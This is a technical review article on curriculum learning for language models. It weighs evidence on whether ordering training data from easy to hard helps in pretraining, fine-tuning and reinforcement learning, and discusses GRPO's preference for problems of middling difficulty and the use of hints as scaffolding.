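The three explanations predict different results from sorting pretraining text from easy to hard. If models learn as pupils do, a model trained on sorted text should outperform one trained on shuffled text, especially when the sorting reflects what people find difficult. If a good shuffle is very hard to beat, the two models should perform equally well, apart from seed noise. If the optimiser is responsible for the effects of ordering, the result should depend on the learning rate and on which text comes last, and sorting from hard to easy might work just as well.

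Experiments so far suggest that easy-to-hard order often speeds up the early part of pretraining. The evidence that it produces a better final model is much weaker.

### A study of more than 200 models

Daniel Campos tried several linguistically motivated curricula in *Curriculum Learning for Language Modeling* (2021) and found no convincing evidence that they improved pretraining. The strongest case for curricula is a study that Zhang and colleagues presented at the EACL conference in March 2026.

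The experiments covered more than 200 models trained on English web text. Most had 500 million weights and trained on 10 billion tokens, which took about 9,250 updates. A few had 1 or 3 billion weights, and the longest run used 100 billion tokens. The main measure was average accuracy on eight benchmarks, mostly of common sense and language understanding.

Zhang and colleagues began with 15 difficulty metrics, dropped those that largely duplicated each other, and kept six:

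- **Flesch Reading Ease:** a readability formula that uses the length of sentences and words
- **MTLD:** the variety of the vocabulary
- **Number of tokens:** the length of the document
- **Compression ratio:** how compactly a compression program can store the text
- **Fertility:** the average number of tokens per word
- **Perplexity:** how badly another language model predicts the text

They used each metric in three ways. The strict order sorted every document from easy to hard. The paced order divided the documents into N equal groups by difficulty and drew randomly within each group, starting with the easiest. If T is the total number of tokens, the number drawn from group i was one of

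linear: t_i = T / N

quadratic: t_i = T · (i + 1)² / Σ (j + 1)², with j from 1 to N

inverse quadratic: t_i = T · (N − i)² / Σ (N − j)², with j from 0 to N − 1

As printed, the quadratic formula counts groups from 1 and the inverse formula from 0, so they aren't exact mirror images. With ten groups and 10 billion tokens, they give these amounts, in billions:

| Group | Linear | Quadratic | Inverse quadratic |
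|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.00 | 0.08 | 2.60 |
| 2nd | 1.00 | 0.18 | 2.10 |
| 3rd | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.66 |
| 4th | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.27 |
| 5th | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 6th | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 7th | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.42 |
| 8th | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.23 |
| 9th | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| Hardest | 1.00 | 2.40 | 0.03 |

Halfway through training, a model on the quadratic schedule has reached the eighth group, while one on the inverse quadratic schedule is still in the third. Both schedules also change how much text the model reads from each group. The three hardest groups supply 60% of the text under quadratic pacing and less than 4% under inverse quadratic pacing, compared with 30% in a random sample. Linear pacing, the third schedule, changes only the order.

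The interleaved order went through the data in ten rounds. Each round moved from the easiest group to the hardest, taking 100 million tokens from each, so the model returned to easy text about every 925 updates.

### What the curricula gained

The table shows the main results for models with 500 million weights. "Fewer steps" means fewer updates to match the shuffled model's best score.

| Metric | Strict order | Best pacing | Interleaved |
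|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | Behind at first, then caught up | Quadratic: final score 1.6% higher | No clear gain |
| MTLD | Best score 1.8% higher, with 17.9% fewer steps | Linear: 31.7% fewer steps | Worse during training |
| Number of tokens | 27.5% fewer steps for a similar score | Quadratic: 29.8% fewer steps, final score 1.1% higher | 23.5% fewer steps |
| Compression ratio | Early lead | Linear: 39.5% fewer steps | Best score 2.2% higher, 41.7% fewer steps |
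| Fertility | Early lead | Linear: 45.3% fewer steps to nearly match | No clear gain |
| Perplexity | Early lead, then a drop | Inverse quadratic | No clear gain |

Models trained in strict easy-to-hard order were ahead of the model trained on shuffled data for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, for every difficulty metric except Flesch Reading Ease. The gap then narrowed, and most of the models finished level with the shuffled one or slightly ahead. This fits the finding that curricula help image classifiers when training is short.

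Zhang and colleagues report savings of 18% to 45% of training steps. The 45% is for reaching 99.5% of the shuffled model's best score, and the largest saving for fully matching that score was 41.7%. Savings in steps can also make a small advantage look large, because scores rise slowly late in training. In a hardware check, a model of this size averaged about 46.5% on the eight benchmarks, and 99.5% of that is only 0.2 points lower. The same model scored 49% on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, so at least that benchmark was too hard to show much difference between models this small.

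The biggest gains came from using a curriculum as a warm-up. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 10 billion tokens sorted by MTLD, then on 10 billion new tokens in random order, and gave the shuffled model the same new tokens. The warmed-up model scored 3.5% higher when the second phase started from the best checkpoint of the first, and 2.6% higher when it started from the last. In a run extended to 100 billion tokens, the gain was about 3.1 percentage points. Models with 1 billion weights gained 2.1% and 3.2% from two different warm-ups, and a model with 3 billion weights gained 2.0%.

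Of these results, the warm-up gains fit the teaching view best. Both models finished on the same shuffled text, so the curriculum model's advantage can't come from seeing better text last. But starting from the best checkpoint skips the remaining sorted text, which was the hardest. The 3.5% gain and the 100-billion-token result may therefore come partly from leaving out that text.

### How far to trust the gains

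Zhang and colleagues trained most of their models only once. They repeated the baseline and six of the strongest curricula twice with fresh samples of text, for three runs each. All six curricula still beat the baseline on average, with little overlap. Their averages are slightly inflated because they include the original runs, which Zhang and colleagues had picked for doing well. All six used linear pacing or interleaving, so the strict-order and warm-up results, including the 3.5% figure, rest on single runs.

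Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.0002 in every run, with no decay. That favors curricula, since Luo and colleagues found that sorting helped most at a constant rate, and that shuffled data with a well-chosen decay did better than sorted data at a constant rate. Zhang and colleagues' curricula may therefore have beaten a baseline that most developers wouldn't use. The main runs were also short by current standards, at 20 tokens per weight compared with about 850 for the smaller Olmo 3 model.

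Their test with reshuffled data suggests that part of the benefit comes from which documents the model reads. They took only the text each curriculum had read before its best checkpoint and shuffled it. Training on this text beat the ordinary shuffled baseline, so leaving out the hardest documents helped even without any ordering. The curricula did better still, but setting the cutoff at each curriculum's best checkpoint favors the curricula, because a high score at one checkpoint is partly luck.

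The results for Flesch Reading Ease have another problem. A higher Flesch score means easier text, and Zhang and colleagues say they sorted by ascending score, but not whether they inverted this metric first. If they didn't, the model read the hardest text first, which might explain why these models, unlike the others, started behind the baseline and were still improving at the end. A reversed run would have shown whether direction mattered, but they didn't do one for any metric.

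### Four rounds of BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears. It should suit curricula well, because the models are small and the organisers' corpus includes speech to children, children's stories and simplified encyclopedia articles.

In the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, 13 of 31 teams tried a curriculum, making it the most popular method. They sorted text by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity, predictability or source. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that most of these teams found no consistent improvement. The best models used an improved network design and trained for hundreds of passes over the data.

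Warstadt and colleagues count the winner of one track among the curricula, but it didn't go from easy to hard. It trained on one source at a time and randomised the order of the sources in every pass. It also created more training examples by combining pieces of text in 40 different ways, which worked better than 40 passes over the original text.

Curricula were again the most popular approach in 2024. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), Hu, Mueller and colleagues compared methods statistically across the submitted models. Using a curriculum was associated with a score 3.6 points lower, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). New training objectives were associated with a gain of 4.5 points and new datasets with a gain of 4.8. Teams chose their own methods, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. The comparison also left out computing power, which was associated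 with higher scores in a separate analysis. Still, the results make a large general benefit from curricula unlikely.

In 2025 the BabyLM organisers limited how much text a model could read, counting repeats, so that teams couldn't win by making hundreds of passes over the data. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curricula were still the most popular method, and that the best entries still changed the training objective or the network. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) keeps the limit for the 2026 round and again requires entrants to submit checkpoints from during training. These checkpoints are useful for testing curricula, because the most consistent benefit of a curriculum is faster learning early in training.

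A related competition for Chinese produced a more positive result. One of its top entries limited training sequences to 32 tokens, then 64, then 128, before using the full length. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that this raised the average language-understanding score to 60.99, from 59.70 for a similar model without the curriculum. Growing the sequence length is already fairly common, and the main baseline in the 2025 BabyLM round did it. But several teams in the first BabyLM round did well with short sequences throughout, so the Chinese gain may come from the short sequences themselves and not from the move to longer ones.

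### CLIMB and its infant-inspired curricula

*CLIMB*, by Martinez, Goriely and McGovern (2023), is the most thorough BabyLM test of the analogy with children, and it won an award for its negative results. Their team trained small models on 10 million words to predict hidden words in a sentence, and built three curricula from research on infants.

The first copied the growth of a child's vocabulary. At the start, an "unknown" marker replaced all but 10% of the tokens. The vocabulary began to grow after 25,000 updates and was complete by update 350,000. One version added words by frequency, and another added them by word class, starting with nouns and verbs, as children do.

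The second curriculum ordered the text. One version moved from speech to children through adult conversation, film subtitles, children's books and simplified Wikipedia to ordinary Wikipedia and older books. Other versions ranked passages by perplexity, measured either with a simple word-frequency model or with the model in training, which re-ranked the remaining text every 25,000 updates. The last version resembles the zone of proximal development because difficulty depends on what the learner can currently do.

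The third curriculum started with an easier task. The model first predicted only the class of a hidden word, choosing either from three options (noun, verb or other) or from ten, and later predicted the exact word. This order is based on evidence that children begin to recognise such categories from about the age of two.

None of the three curricula consistently beat the same model trained without one. They produced small gains on some tests and losses on others. For the third curriculum, training on both tasks at once generally worked better than starting with the easier one. In the text-ordering experiments, schedules that increased difficulty quickly at the start usually beat those that increased it steadily. Both results suggest that models gained little from a long period on easy material alone.

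Martinez and colleagues also show how much the baseline matters. Their ordinary model scored 75.4% on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Warstadt and colleagues report that the organisers' best baseline, trained on the same amount of text, scored 63%. A team that added a curriculum to a well-tuned model and compared it only with the organisers' baseline could have mistaken a gain of about 12 points from tuning for an effect of the curriculum.

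### Training from hard to easy

*On the impact of pretraining data ordering* (2026), a study from Italy's National Research Council, gives the best-controlled test of whether the direction of the ordering matters. Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues trained models with 65 million weights on three passes through 10 million sentences from Italian Wikipedia. They sorted the sentences by length, by the Gulpease readability formula (which uses sentence and word length), and by Read-IT, which also considers vocabulary and grammar. They ran each order forwards and backwards with three seeds. For comparison, they trained 30 models in random order for each of two network designs, one like BERT, which predicts hidden words, and one like GPT-2, which predicts the next word.

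The final models were almost equally good at labelling parts of speech, predicting how complex people find a sentence, and detecting sentiment. Differences were typically about 0.01 on scales that run to about 1, and the curricula did slightly worse than random order more often than they did better. The clearest gain came from ordering text from hard to easy by Gulpease, with which the GPT-2-style models scored 0.742 on sentiment, compared with an average of 0.721 for random order. But with 48 comparisons (six orderings on eight scores), one or two exceptions like this are unsurprising.

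The direction of the ordering did affect what the models learned during pretraining. Dini and colleagues tested how well they could read 60 properties of a sentence, such as its length or number of pronouns, from a model's internal activity. Models trained from long sentences to short, or from hard to easy by Gulpease, did noticeably worse on average than the random-order models. This gives some support for easy-first order over its reverse. But the easy-first models didn't systematically beat the random-order models, and short-to-long was the worst order for the BERT-style network.

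The lasting improvements mostly matched the property Dini and colleagues had sorted by. For example, sorting by Gulpease readability score in either direction made word length easier to read from the model's activity. The theory that easy text lays the groundwork for harder text doesn't predict this, because hard-to-easy order puts the easy text last. Dini and colleagues suggest that the effects come less from rising difficulty than from grouping similar sentences together.

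Their study also shows two ways a curriculum can appear to speed up learning. First, training loss fell faster at the start of the easy-first runs, but short and simple sentences are easier to predict, so the loss would have been lower even if the model had learned nothing extra. Second, comparing models after the same number of updates can be unfair when sentences differ in length. After 4,000 updates, the BERT-style model had been trained on 8.7 million tokens in the short-first order and 60 million in the long-first order. The long-first model seemed to learn some properties sooner, but that advantage disappeared when Dini and colleagues compared the models at equal token counts. Zhang and colleagues avoided the second problem by using batches with a fixed number of tokens.

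Sorting sentences by length did cut the BERT-style model's training time, from 7 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours 18 minutes, because batches of similar-length sentences need less padding. Training took the same time whether the shortest or longest sentences came first, so the speedup had nothing to do with easy-to-hard teaching.

Few other studies have tested reversed order. According to Dini and colleagues, Agrawal and colleagues pretrained BERT on text sorted in both directions by readability and vocabulary richness, and reported better results than with random order. The strongest evidence that direction matters is still Elgaar and Amiri's reverse-order control, but it covered only one metric in a small model. Schoenegger and colleagues found neither direction consistently better.

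### Human difficulty against statistical difficulty

If curricula work because models learn as people do, sorting by what people find hard should beat sorting by a purely statistical score. The experiments don't show this consistently.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, only the metric designed for human readers didn't help early in strict training, when starting with easy text should help most. Compression ratio, a purely statistical measure, gave the largest gain in interleaved training and saved almost 40% of steps with linear pacing. But perplexity, also a statistical measure, did worse than most of the others.

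Dini and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with the analogy. Read-IT, the most sophisticated of their three measures of human difficulty, should have had the largest effect, but the models trained on text in Read-IT order were the most like those trained in random order. The cruder measures had larger effects, often harmful ones.

The age at which people learn words is perhaps the most direct measure of developmental order. Elgaar and Amiri used it to order the data in one of their three curricula. All three prevented late instability in small models, so that benefit wasn't specific to developmental order.

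CLIMB provides the best evidence for using human judgment to order training text. Ordering the text from children's speech to Wikipedia did better on BLiMP than every perplexity ranking, and with the faster schedule it also beat the baseline model, which had no curriculum. Models trained with perplexity rankings beat the baseline in only one of 24 tests. In *Beyond Shallow Heuristics*, starting with text in simple language also helped, but ordering by any of three automatic metrics did not.

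A simpler explanation than developmental order is that perplexity doesn't distinguish difficult text from bad text. It is high for advanced writing, but also for garbled pages, lists and broken tables, so sorting by it leaves a lot of junk for the end. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why their models trained in perplexity order got worse late in training. A person who ranks Wikipedia above children's speech avoids this problem, so human labels may be better at separating difficult text from bad text without being a better guide to what a model should learn first.

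### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would use documents on which people and models disagree about difficulty. Code is often easy for a model to predict but hard for most people to read, while casual conversation can be the reverse. An experimenter could remove the junk, then sort the remaining documents within each source twice, once by human difficulty ratings and once by a model's loss. Sorting within sources would keep the mix of code, conversation and encyclopedia articles constant throughout training. Using each sort in both directions and adding a shuffled control would give five orderings of the same text.

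Every model would then finish training on the same shuffled text while the learning rate decays, and the experimenter would compare their losses on new documents. If the teaching view is right, the human easy-to-hard order should beat shuffling, its reverse and the model-based order, with the largest gain on documents that people find hard. If both directions do equally well and beat shuffling, grouping similar documents is the more likely cause. If all five models end with the same loss, any early lead didn't last.

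This would be feasible with small models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports shuffle noise with a standard deviation of 0.0072. At that noise level, about eight runs per ordering would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 in the final loss. Five orderings would take about 40 runs, a fifth as many as Zhang and colleagues trained.

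## Does difficulty order help in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Difficulty is easier to measure after pretraining, because much of the training data then consists of questions with known answers. Developers can rank these by school stage, by the number of steps in the solution, or by how often the model gets them right. In fine-tuning, neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy order has reliably beaten random order. In reinforcement learning, problems the model solves only some of the time give a stronger training signal, but this follows from how the method computes its updates and doesn't depend on any theory of teaching.

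### A school curriculum for a language model

In *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum*, Lee, Cho and Yoo (2023) treated a language model as a pupil about to go from secondary school to university. They took 45 subjects from an international school syllabus and university catalogues, and had ChatGPT list 5,600 concepts and write questions and answers about them. The questions covered the lowest three levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 ranking of thinking skills, which are remembering, understanding and applying. They left out the higher levels (analysing, evaluating and creating) because those questions often have no clear answer. After filtering, they had 66,000 questions.

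They fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 13 billion weights, on these questions in five orders. The interleaved order went up through Bloom's levels once for the whole dataset, rotating through the subjects at each level, much like C1 A1 C2 A2 C3 A3. The blocked order finished one subject before starting the next, like C1 C2 C3 A1 A2 A3. The clustered order finished one concept at a time, and the spiral order kept returning to each concept at varying levels. The fifth order was random. The last column of the table gives each order's average score on nine benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and language.

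| Order | MMLU (exam questions) | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved | 57.74 | 65.7 |
| Blocked | 55.63 | 63.7 |
| Spiral | 54.46 | 63.4 |
| Random | 54.76 | 63.3 |
| Clustered | 55.24 | 63.1 |
| No fine-tuning | 54.99 | 63.1 |

The interleaved model scored highest of the five on eight of the nine benchmarks. All five models trained on the same questions, so better data can't explain this. Random order also mixes the subjects, so the main difference between the interleaved and random runs is that the interleaved questions rise steadily through Bloom's levels. This is some of the best evidence for teaching models from simple to complex.

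Lee and colleagues report only one result per order and didn't test the reverse order. The interleaved run ended with questions about applying knowledge, which may be the most similar to the benchmark questions, so training on them last could explain some of the gain.

The other three planned orders, also based on ideas in education, did about as well as random order. Lee and colleagues suggest that large batches are the reason. Each update averages over many questions, which can hide a rise in difficulty within a single concept but not a rise across the whole dataset. If they are right, someone choosing among these four orders would have needed to know the batch size as well as the educational research.

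### Mastery learning as a set of thresholds

He et al. built a more elaborate system, in which a small model must reach 90% of a large model's score before it moves on. The large model divides a subject into topics, and both models take a test on each one. A topic counts as a gap if the small model scores more than 30% below the large one. The system treats one topic as a prerequisite for another if the small model does much better on the second after mastering the first. The large model then writes training examples for the most important gaps, with prerequisites first. It also adapts them to the small model, for example by splitting solutions into steps or comparing a derivative to a car's speedometer.

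They compared this with eight other ways of generating training data. The table gives results for a small model with 3 billion weights, learning from OpenAI's o1. MADA, the strongest competitor, prompts the large model for several kinds of answer to each question.

| Version | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.24 | 5.79 | 22.46 |
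| MADA | 52.04 | 13.15 | 33.39 |
| Full method | 55.79 | 15.53 | 40.64 |
| Topics in random order | 51.68 | 13.77 | 40.21 |
| Examples not adapted | 54.72 | 15.01 | 36.48 |

The gains over MADA are large, and training took about as long. Order seems to matter for mathematics, since putting the topics in random order lowered the GSM8K score by 4.1 points, to slightly below MADA's. In programming, random order lowered the score by only 0.4 points, so almost all of the gain there came from which examples the large model wrote and how it wrote them.

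Even the mathematics result doesn't fully isolate the effect of order. The random-order version also removes the 90% test and the remedial lessons, so the small model may have trained on a different amount of material. In addition, it shuffles whole topics rather than individual examples. The standard baseline, which mixes examples from all topics, might have done better.

The thresholds are weak evidence for the theories. Scores peaked when the limit on the change in difficulty was about 15%, but the printed formula doesn't limit how much harder a stage can be, so the peak is little evidence about the right step up. Better data also made a much bigger difference than order. Putting topics in prerequisite order raised the score on a harder mathematics competition from 5.42 to 6.29. Replacing the 3,000 examples that the large model starts from with better ones then raised it to 27.52.

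He and colleagues attribute the benefit to shaping "the optimization landscape", for instance by keeping unsolvable examples from dominating the gradients. They don't claim that the small model learns as a person does. By their account, the teaching theories led them to a useful design, but it works for a reason closer to the optimiser explanation.

### Easy first against hard first

The most detailed test of direction in fine-tuning is by Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 20,000 mathematics problems, sorted in both directions by five kinds of difficulty:

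- **Problem difficulty:** the number of steps, the notation, how hard the question is to understand, or how often the model solves it
- **Surprisal:** how improbable the model finds the text
- **Confidence margin:** how far the model prefers its first choice of token to its second
- **Predictive uncertainty:** how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible tokens
- **Decision variability:** how much the model's success varies from one attempt to the next

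Neither direction won consistently. These are the results for sorting by the number of steps:

| Model and test | Random | Fewest steps first | Most steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 53.52 | 54.30 | 56.05 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 60.35 | 59.77 | 65.62 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 62.50 | 60.35 | 70.90 |
| Gemma, MATH | 21.68 | 25.78 | 19.53 |
| Mistral, MATH | 18.75 | 16.41 | 17.58 |
| Llama, MATH | 18.55 | 21.88 | 20.31 |

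On the easier test, GSM8K, all three models did best when the longest problems came first. On the harder test, two of the three did best when the shortest came first. Recency could explain this pattern, because a model that starts with long problems finishes on short ones, which are more like those in GSM8K. A teacher would have expected starting with short problems to help on both tests.

The results are too noisy to support a stronger conclusion. Each test had 512 problems, so a score near 60% has a margin of error of about four points, and Jia and colleagues compared 20 orderings for each model with a single random-order run. On ASDiv, another test of word problems, Gemma and Mistral each scored higher with 18 of the 20 orderings than with random order. Either sorting helps in either direction, or the random-order runs scored low by chance. Two rows of Mistral's results are also identical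 even though they cover different kinds of difficulty, which looks like a copying error. The paper's labels can mislead too, because "reverse" order by confidence margin starts with the problems on which the model is most confident, which a teacher would call easy first.

Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, varied the difficulty of a teacher's language. The student was a model with 125 million weights, already trained on 100 million words. In each of five rounds, the teacher, a larger chatbot, wrote replies at one level of the European scale for language learners, and training made these replies more probable than the student's own. One run went up the scale from A2 (elementary) to C2 (close to a native speaker), and another went down.

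The two runs finished with average benchmark scores of 30.727 and 30.728. The upward run did better on a combined measure of vocabulary and cohesion, at 0.465 against 0.399, but after four rounds the gap had been only 0.007. Each direction had only one run. The chatbot also chose each reply from only five candidates, so the levels may not have differed much. Salhan and colleagues think this may have weakened their results.

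The strongest evidence against an effect of difficulty order comes from *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated arithmetic and logic puzzles whose difficulty they could set exactly, such as by the number of reasoning steps. They trained six models of up to 9 billion weights with random, easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed orders, using the same number of updates for each. No order gave a consistent benefit in either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For example, a model with a billion weights was trained by reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems of one to five steps. Its accuracy on problems with 11 or more steps rose from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with easy-to-hard order.

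A curriculum should have helped in this setting, because the hard puzzles consist of the same steps as the easy ones. But Mordig and colleagues mainly compared final results, and they note that a curriculum might still speed up learning.

### Why problems of middling difficulty give the strongest signal

When answers are simply right or wrong, each gets a reward of 1 or 0. A common reinforcement learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares a group of answers to the same problem by computing an advantage for each:

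advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If four of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is right, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

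Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p. The average reward is p, and its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 0.5. The chance that all G answers are right is p^G, and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)^G. A group therefore contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | Variance | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 32 |
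|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Other derivations also find that the benefit peaks at a success rate of 0.5, but they differ on how quickly it falls away from there. *Actor-Curator* (2026) shows that the average size of the advantages in a group is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers in that group. At p = 0.9, this is 60% of its maximum. In the simplified model of learning in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the speed of improvement is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), which at p = 0.9 is about a fifth of its maximum.

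The success rate has to be for a single problem. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a predicted rate of about 50% for a problem doesn't mean the model will solve it half the time. A topic with an average rate of 50% could consist of problems the model always solves and problems it never solves, none of which would teach it anything.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that failed for this reason. The developers chose a task that the model never solved, so every group contained only failures and the reward stayed flat from the first step. They recommend checking for mixed groups at the start, and changing the task if there are none, instead of waiting 156 steps as they did.

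This argument gives a reason to start with easier problems when the target is too hard for the model. It doesn't imply that easy-to-hard order beats random order on a dataset with a range of difficulties, because a random sample already includes problems the model can sometimes solve. Mordig and colleagues may have found no benefit because their models could already solve some of the training puzzles. The argument also doesn't apply directly to preference training, where difficulty can mean how similar two answers are in quality.

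### Choosing problems by success rate

Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested whether problems with the strongest signal also produce the best model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. Some runs updated the model only on problems where its current success rate was within a chosen range. The table gives average accuracy over three seeds.

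| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.44% |
| Only problems with 37.5–62.5% success | 64.49% |
| Easy-to-hard order, fixed before training | 65.22% |
| Bands that get harder, ending at 25–50% success | 65.91% |
| The same, then 100 updates at 12.5–37.5% success | 64.05% |

Training only on medium-difficulty problems did no better than ordinary training. Moving on to somewhat harder ones gained about 1.5 points, with a gain in all three seeds. The comparison is also fairly strict, because Li and colleagues report the first three methods' best test scores from any point in training but used separate problems to choose when to stop the harder bands.

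The formula is symmetrical, so a problem with 25% success gives as strong a signal as one with 75%. But the model has more to gain from the harder problem, which may explain why the best band was below 50%. The formula can't explain why accuracy then fell in the hardest band, because every group there had one to three right answers out of eight, so none was unanimous. The model may have overfitted to a smaller set of problems or become worse at easier ones.

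A simple easy-to-hard order did almost as well as the moving bands, which were ahead by only 0.23 and 0.38 points with two of the seeds. This was true even though the difficulty of individual problems changed a lot during training. In an ordinary run, only 21% of the problems that started in the middle band were still there at the end. The overall difficulty ranking changed less, with a correlation of 0.81 between start and end.

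*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) found that the best schedule varied by task. On Sudoku puzzles, an easy-to-hard curriculum scored 0.205 and random order scored 0.164. On arithmetic word problems, a schedule that mixed difficulty levels did best, with 0.390 against 0.350 for the curriculum. On programming, random order did best, with 0.607 against 0.580.

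Choosing problems by success rate can also save computation, since writing the answers is usually the most computationally intensive part of this kind of training. Li and colleagues' method doesn't save this computation, because the model has to write all eight answers before the program decides whether to use them. *SPEED-RL* (2025) proposes writing only four to eight answers at first and continuing only if the problem looks suitable. Suppose a developer wants 32 answers per problem and drops any problem whose first eight answers are all correct or all wrong. A problem with 99% success would need about 10 answers on average, while one with 50% success would still need almost all 32. The saving therefore depends on how many problems the model always solves or never solves.

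Another approach estimates difficulty before training. In *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025), a reference model attempts every problem and gives it a difficulty score. The program then picks the problems closest to a target difficulty, raising the target if the model being trained succeeds too often and lowering it after too many failures. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, describes this as a feedback loop. Of the target success rates tested in the 2025 paper, 50% worked best. That differs from Li and colleagues' result, but the batches were different too. A batch chosen for average difficulty can include problems with success rates well above and below 50%.

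Difficulty scores assigned before training go out of date, so *Learning Like Humans* (2025) proposes having the model re-rank each batch of problems just before training on it. This takes less compute than re-ranking the whole dataset.

Developers already use such methods in full training runs. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a scheduler that adjusts difficulty during training, and repeated filtering that removes problems as they become too easy. It gives another reason for removing easy problems, which is that the programs that check answers make mistakes. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of its correct answers, about half of the recorded failures are actually correct answers.

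### Is this the zone of proximal development?

Vygotsky and the formula both recommend tasks near the limit of what the learner can do. But his zone covers problems that a learner can solve only with help, whereas GRPO scores only the model's unaided attempts. A model with a 50% success rate on a problem can already sometimes solve it unaided. A problem at the centre of Vygotsky's zone would have a success rate near zero, so it would teach the model almost nothing.

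The useful range also depends on the number of attempts sampled per problem, which is not a property of the learner. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces a mixed group 8% of the time with eight attempts and 92% of the time with 256. A developer can therefore make much harder problems useful by sampling more attempts. Nothing in Vygotsky's theory suggests that a child's zone would widen because a teacher compared more of the child's attempts.

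In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns from a written solution, so a problem it always fails can still produce a large update. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer problems of medium difficulty there, but a general theory of learning might. Jia and colleagues trained Llama on one third of the problems at a time. When they ranked the problems by success rate, the middle third helped most. When they ranked them by p(1 − p), the middle third again did better than the top third, which contains the problems with success rates closest to 50%. Medium difficulty may therefore help in fine-tuning too, but the benefit apparently doesn't peak at a 50% success rate. They tested only one model and didn't repeat the runs.

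These results don't confirm Vygotsky's theory, because the success-rate rule follows from the method's arithmetic alone.

Researchers could test Vygotsky's own idea on problems that a model never solves alone. They would give the model a standard hint for each problem and separate the problems it then solves from those it still can't. They would fine-tune one copy of the model on full solutions to the first set and another on full solutions to the second, then test both copies on new problems of each kind. Vygotsky's theory predicts that the first copy will improve more, whereas the success-rate formula predicts no difference because the unaided success rate is zero in both sets.

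### Hints and partial solutions

Helping a model during training resembles scaffolding more closely than any choice of problems does. Mordig and colleagues conclude that language models "do not seem to benefit from the same form of scaffolding" as people, and cite the study of children building a pyramid of blocks. But the tutor in that study helped the children with a task that was too hard for them. Mordig and colleagues changed only the order of the puzzles and gave no help, so their result counts against easy-to-hard order but not against scaffolding.

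In reinforcement learning, a developer could help the model by supplying part of a solution. Suppose a problem takes four steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem less than 1% of the time, and only about 6% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. If the developer supplies the first three steps, the model has to write only the last one, so its success rate rises to 30% and 94% of groups contain both.

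Once training has raised success on the last step to 90%, the developer supplies only the first two steps, and the model's success rate is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. If each step improves in the same way, the model has a 22% chance of solving the problem when it first tries all four steps alone. The developer gradually withdraws help on the same problem, which is much closer to what the tutor did than sorting problems by difficulty. This method also uses problems that success-rate methods would discard.

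A model trained with hints may learn to depend on them. A hint may give away the insight that the problem was meant to teach, so higher scores with hints don't show that the model can solve more problems without them. A fair test would measure unaided success on new problems and compare training with hints to training on problems the model can sometimes solve alone, using the same amount of computation.

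Developers have begun to use such help. *Progressive Mastery* (2025) notes that developers usually exclude problems that are too hard for a model, and it combines guided prompting with a curriculum based on the model's own ability. It reports improvements in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but gains from the combination don't show how much the guidance contributed.

The experiments by He and colleagues better separate the effects of help and order. The help consisted of adapting the examples to the small model by splitting up solutions and using familiar comparisons. It mattered more than order in programming, where leaving it out lowered scores by 4.2 points and randomising the topics lowered them by 0.4. It mattered less than order in school mathematics, where leaving it out lowered scores by 1.1 points and randomising the topics lowered them by 4.1.

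Salhan and colleagues also suggest that feedback on what the student has just said may be more useful than examples at a chosen level. In another of their experiments, the teacher rewrote the student's replies without following a sequence of language levels. The best model from that experiment scored 30.899 on the benchmarks and 0.496 on vocabulary and cohesion, both higher than the final scores of the runs that moved up or down the levels. But the teacher that rewrote replies was a different and larger model, which may explain the improvement.

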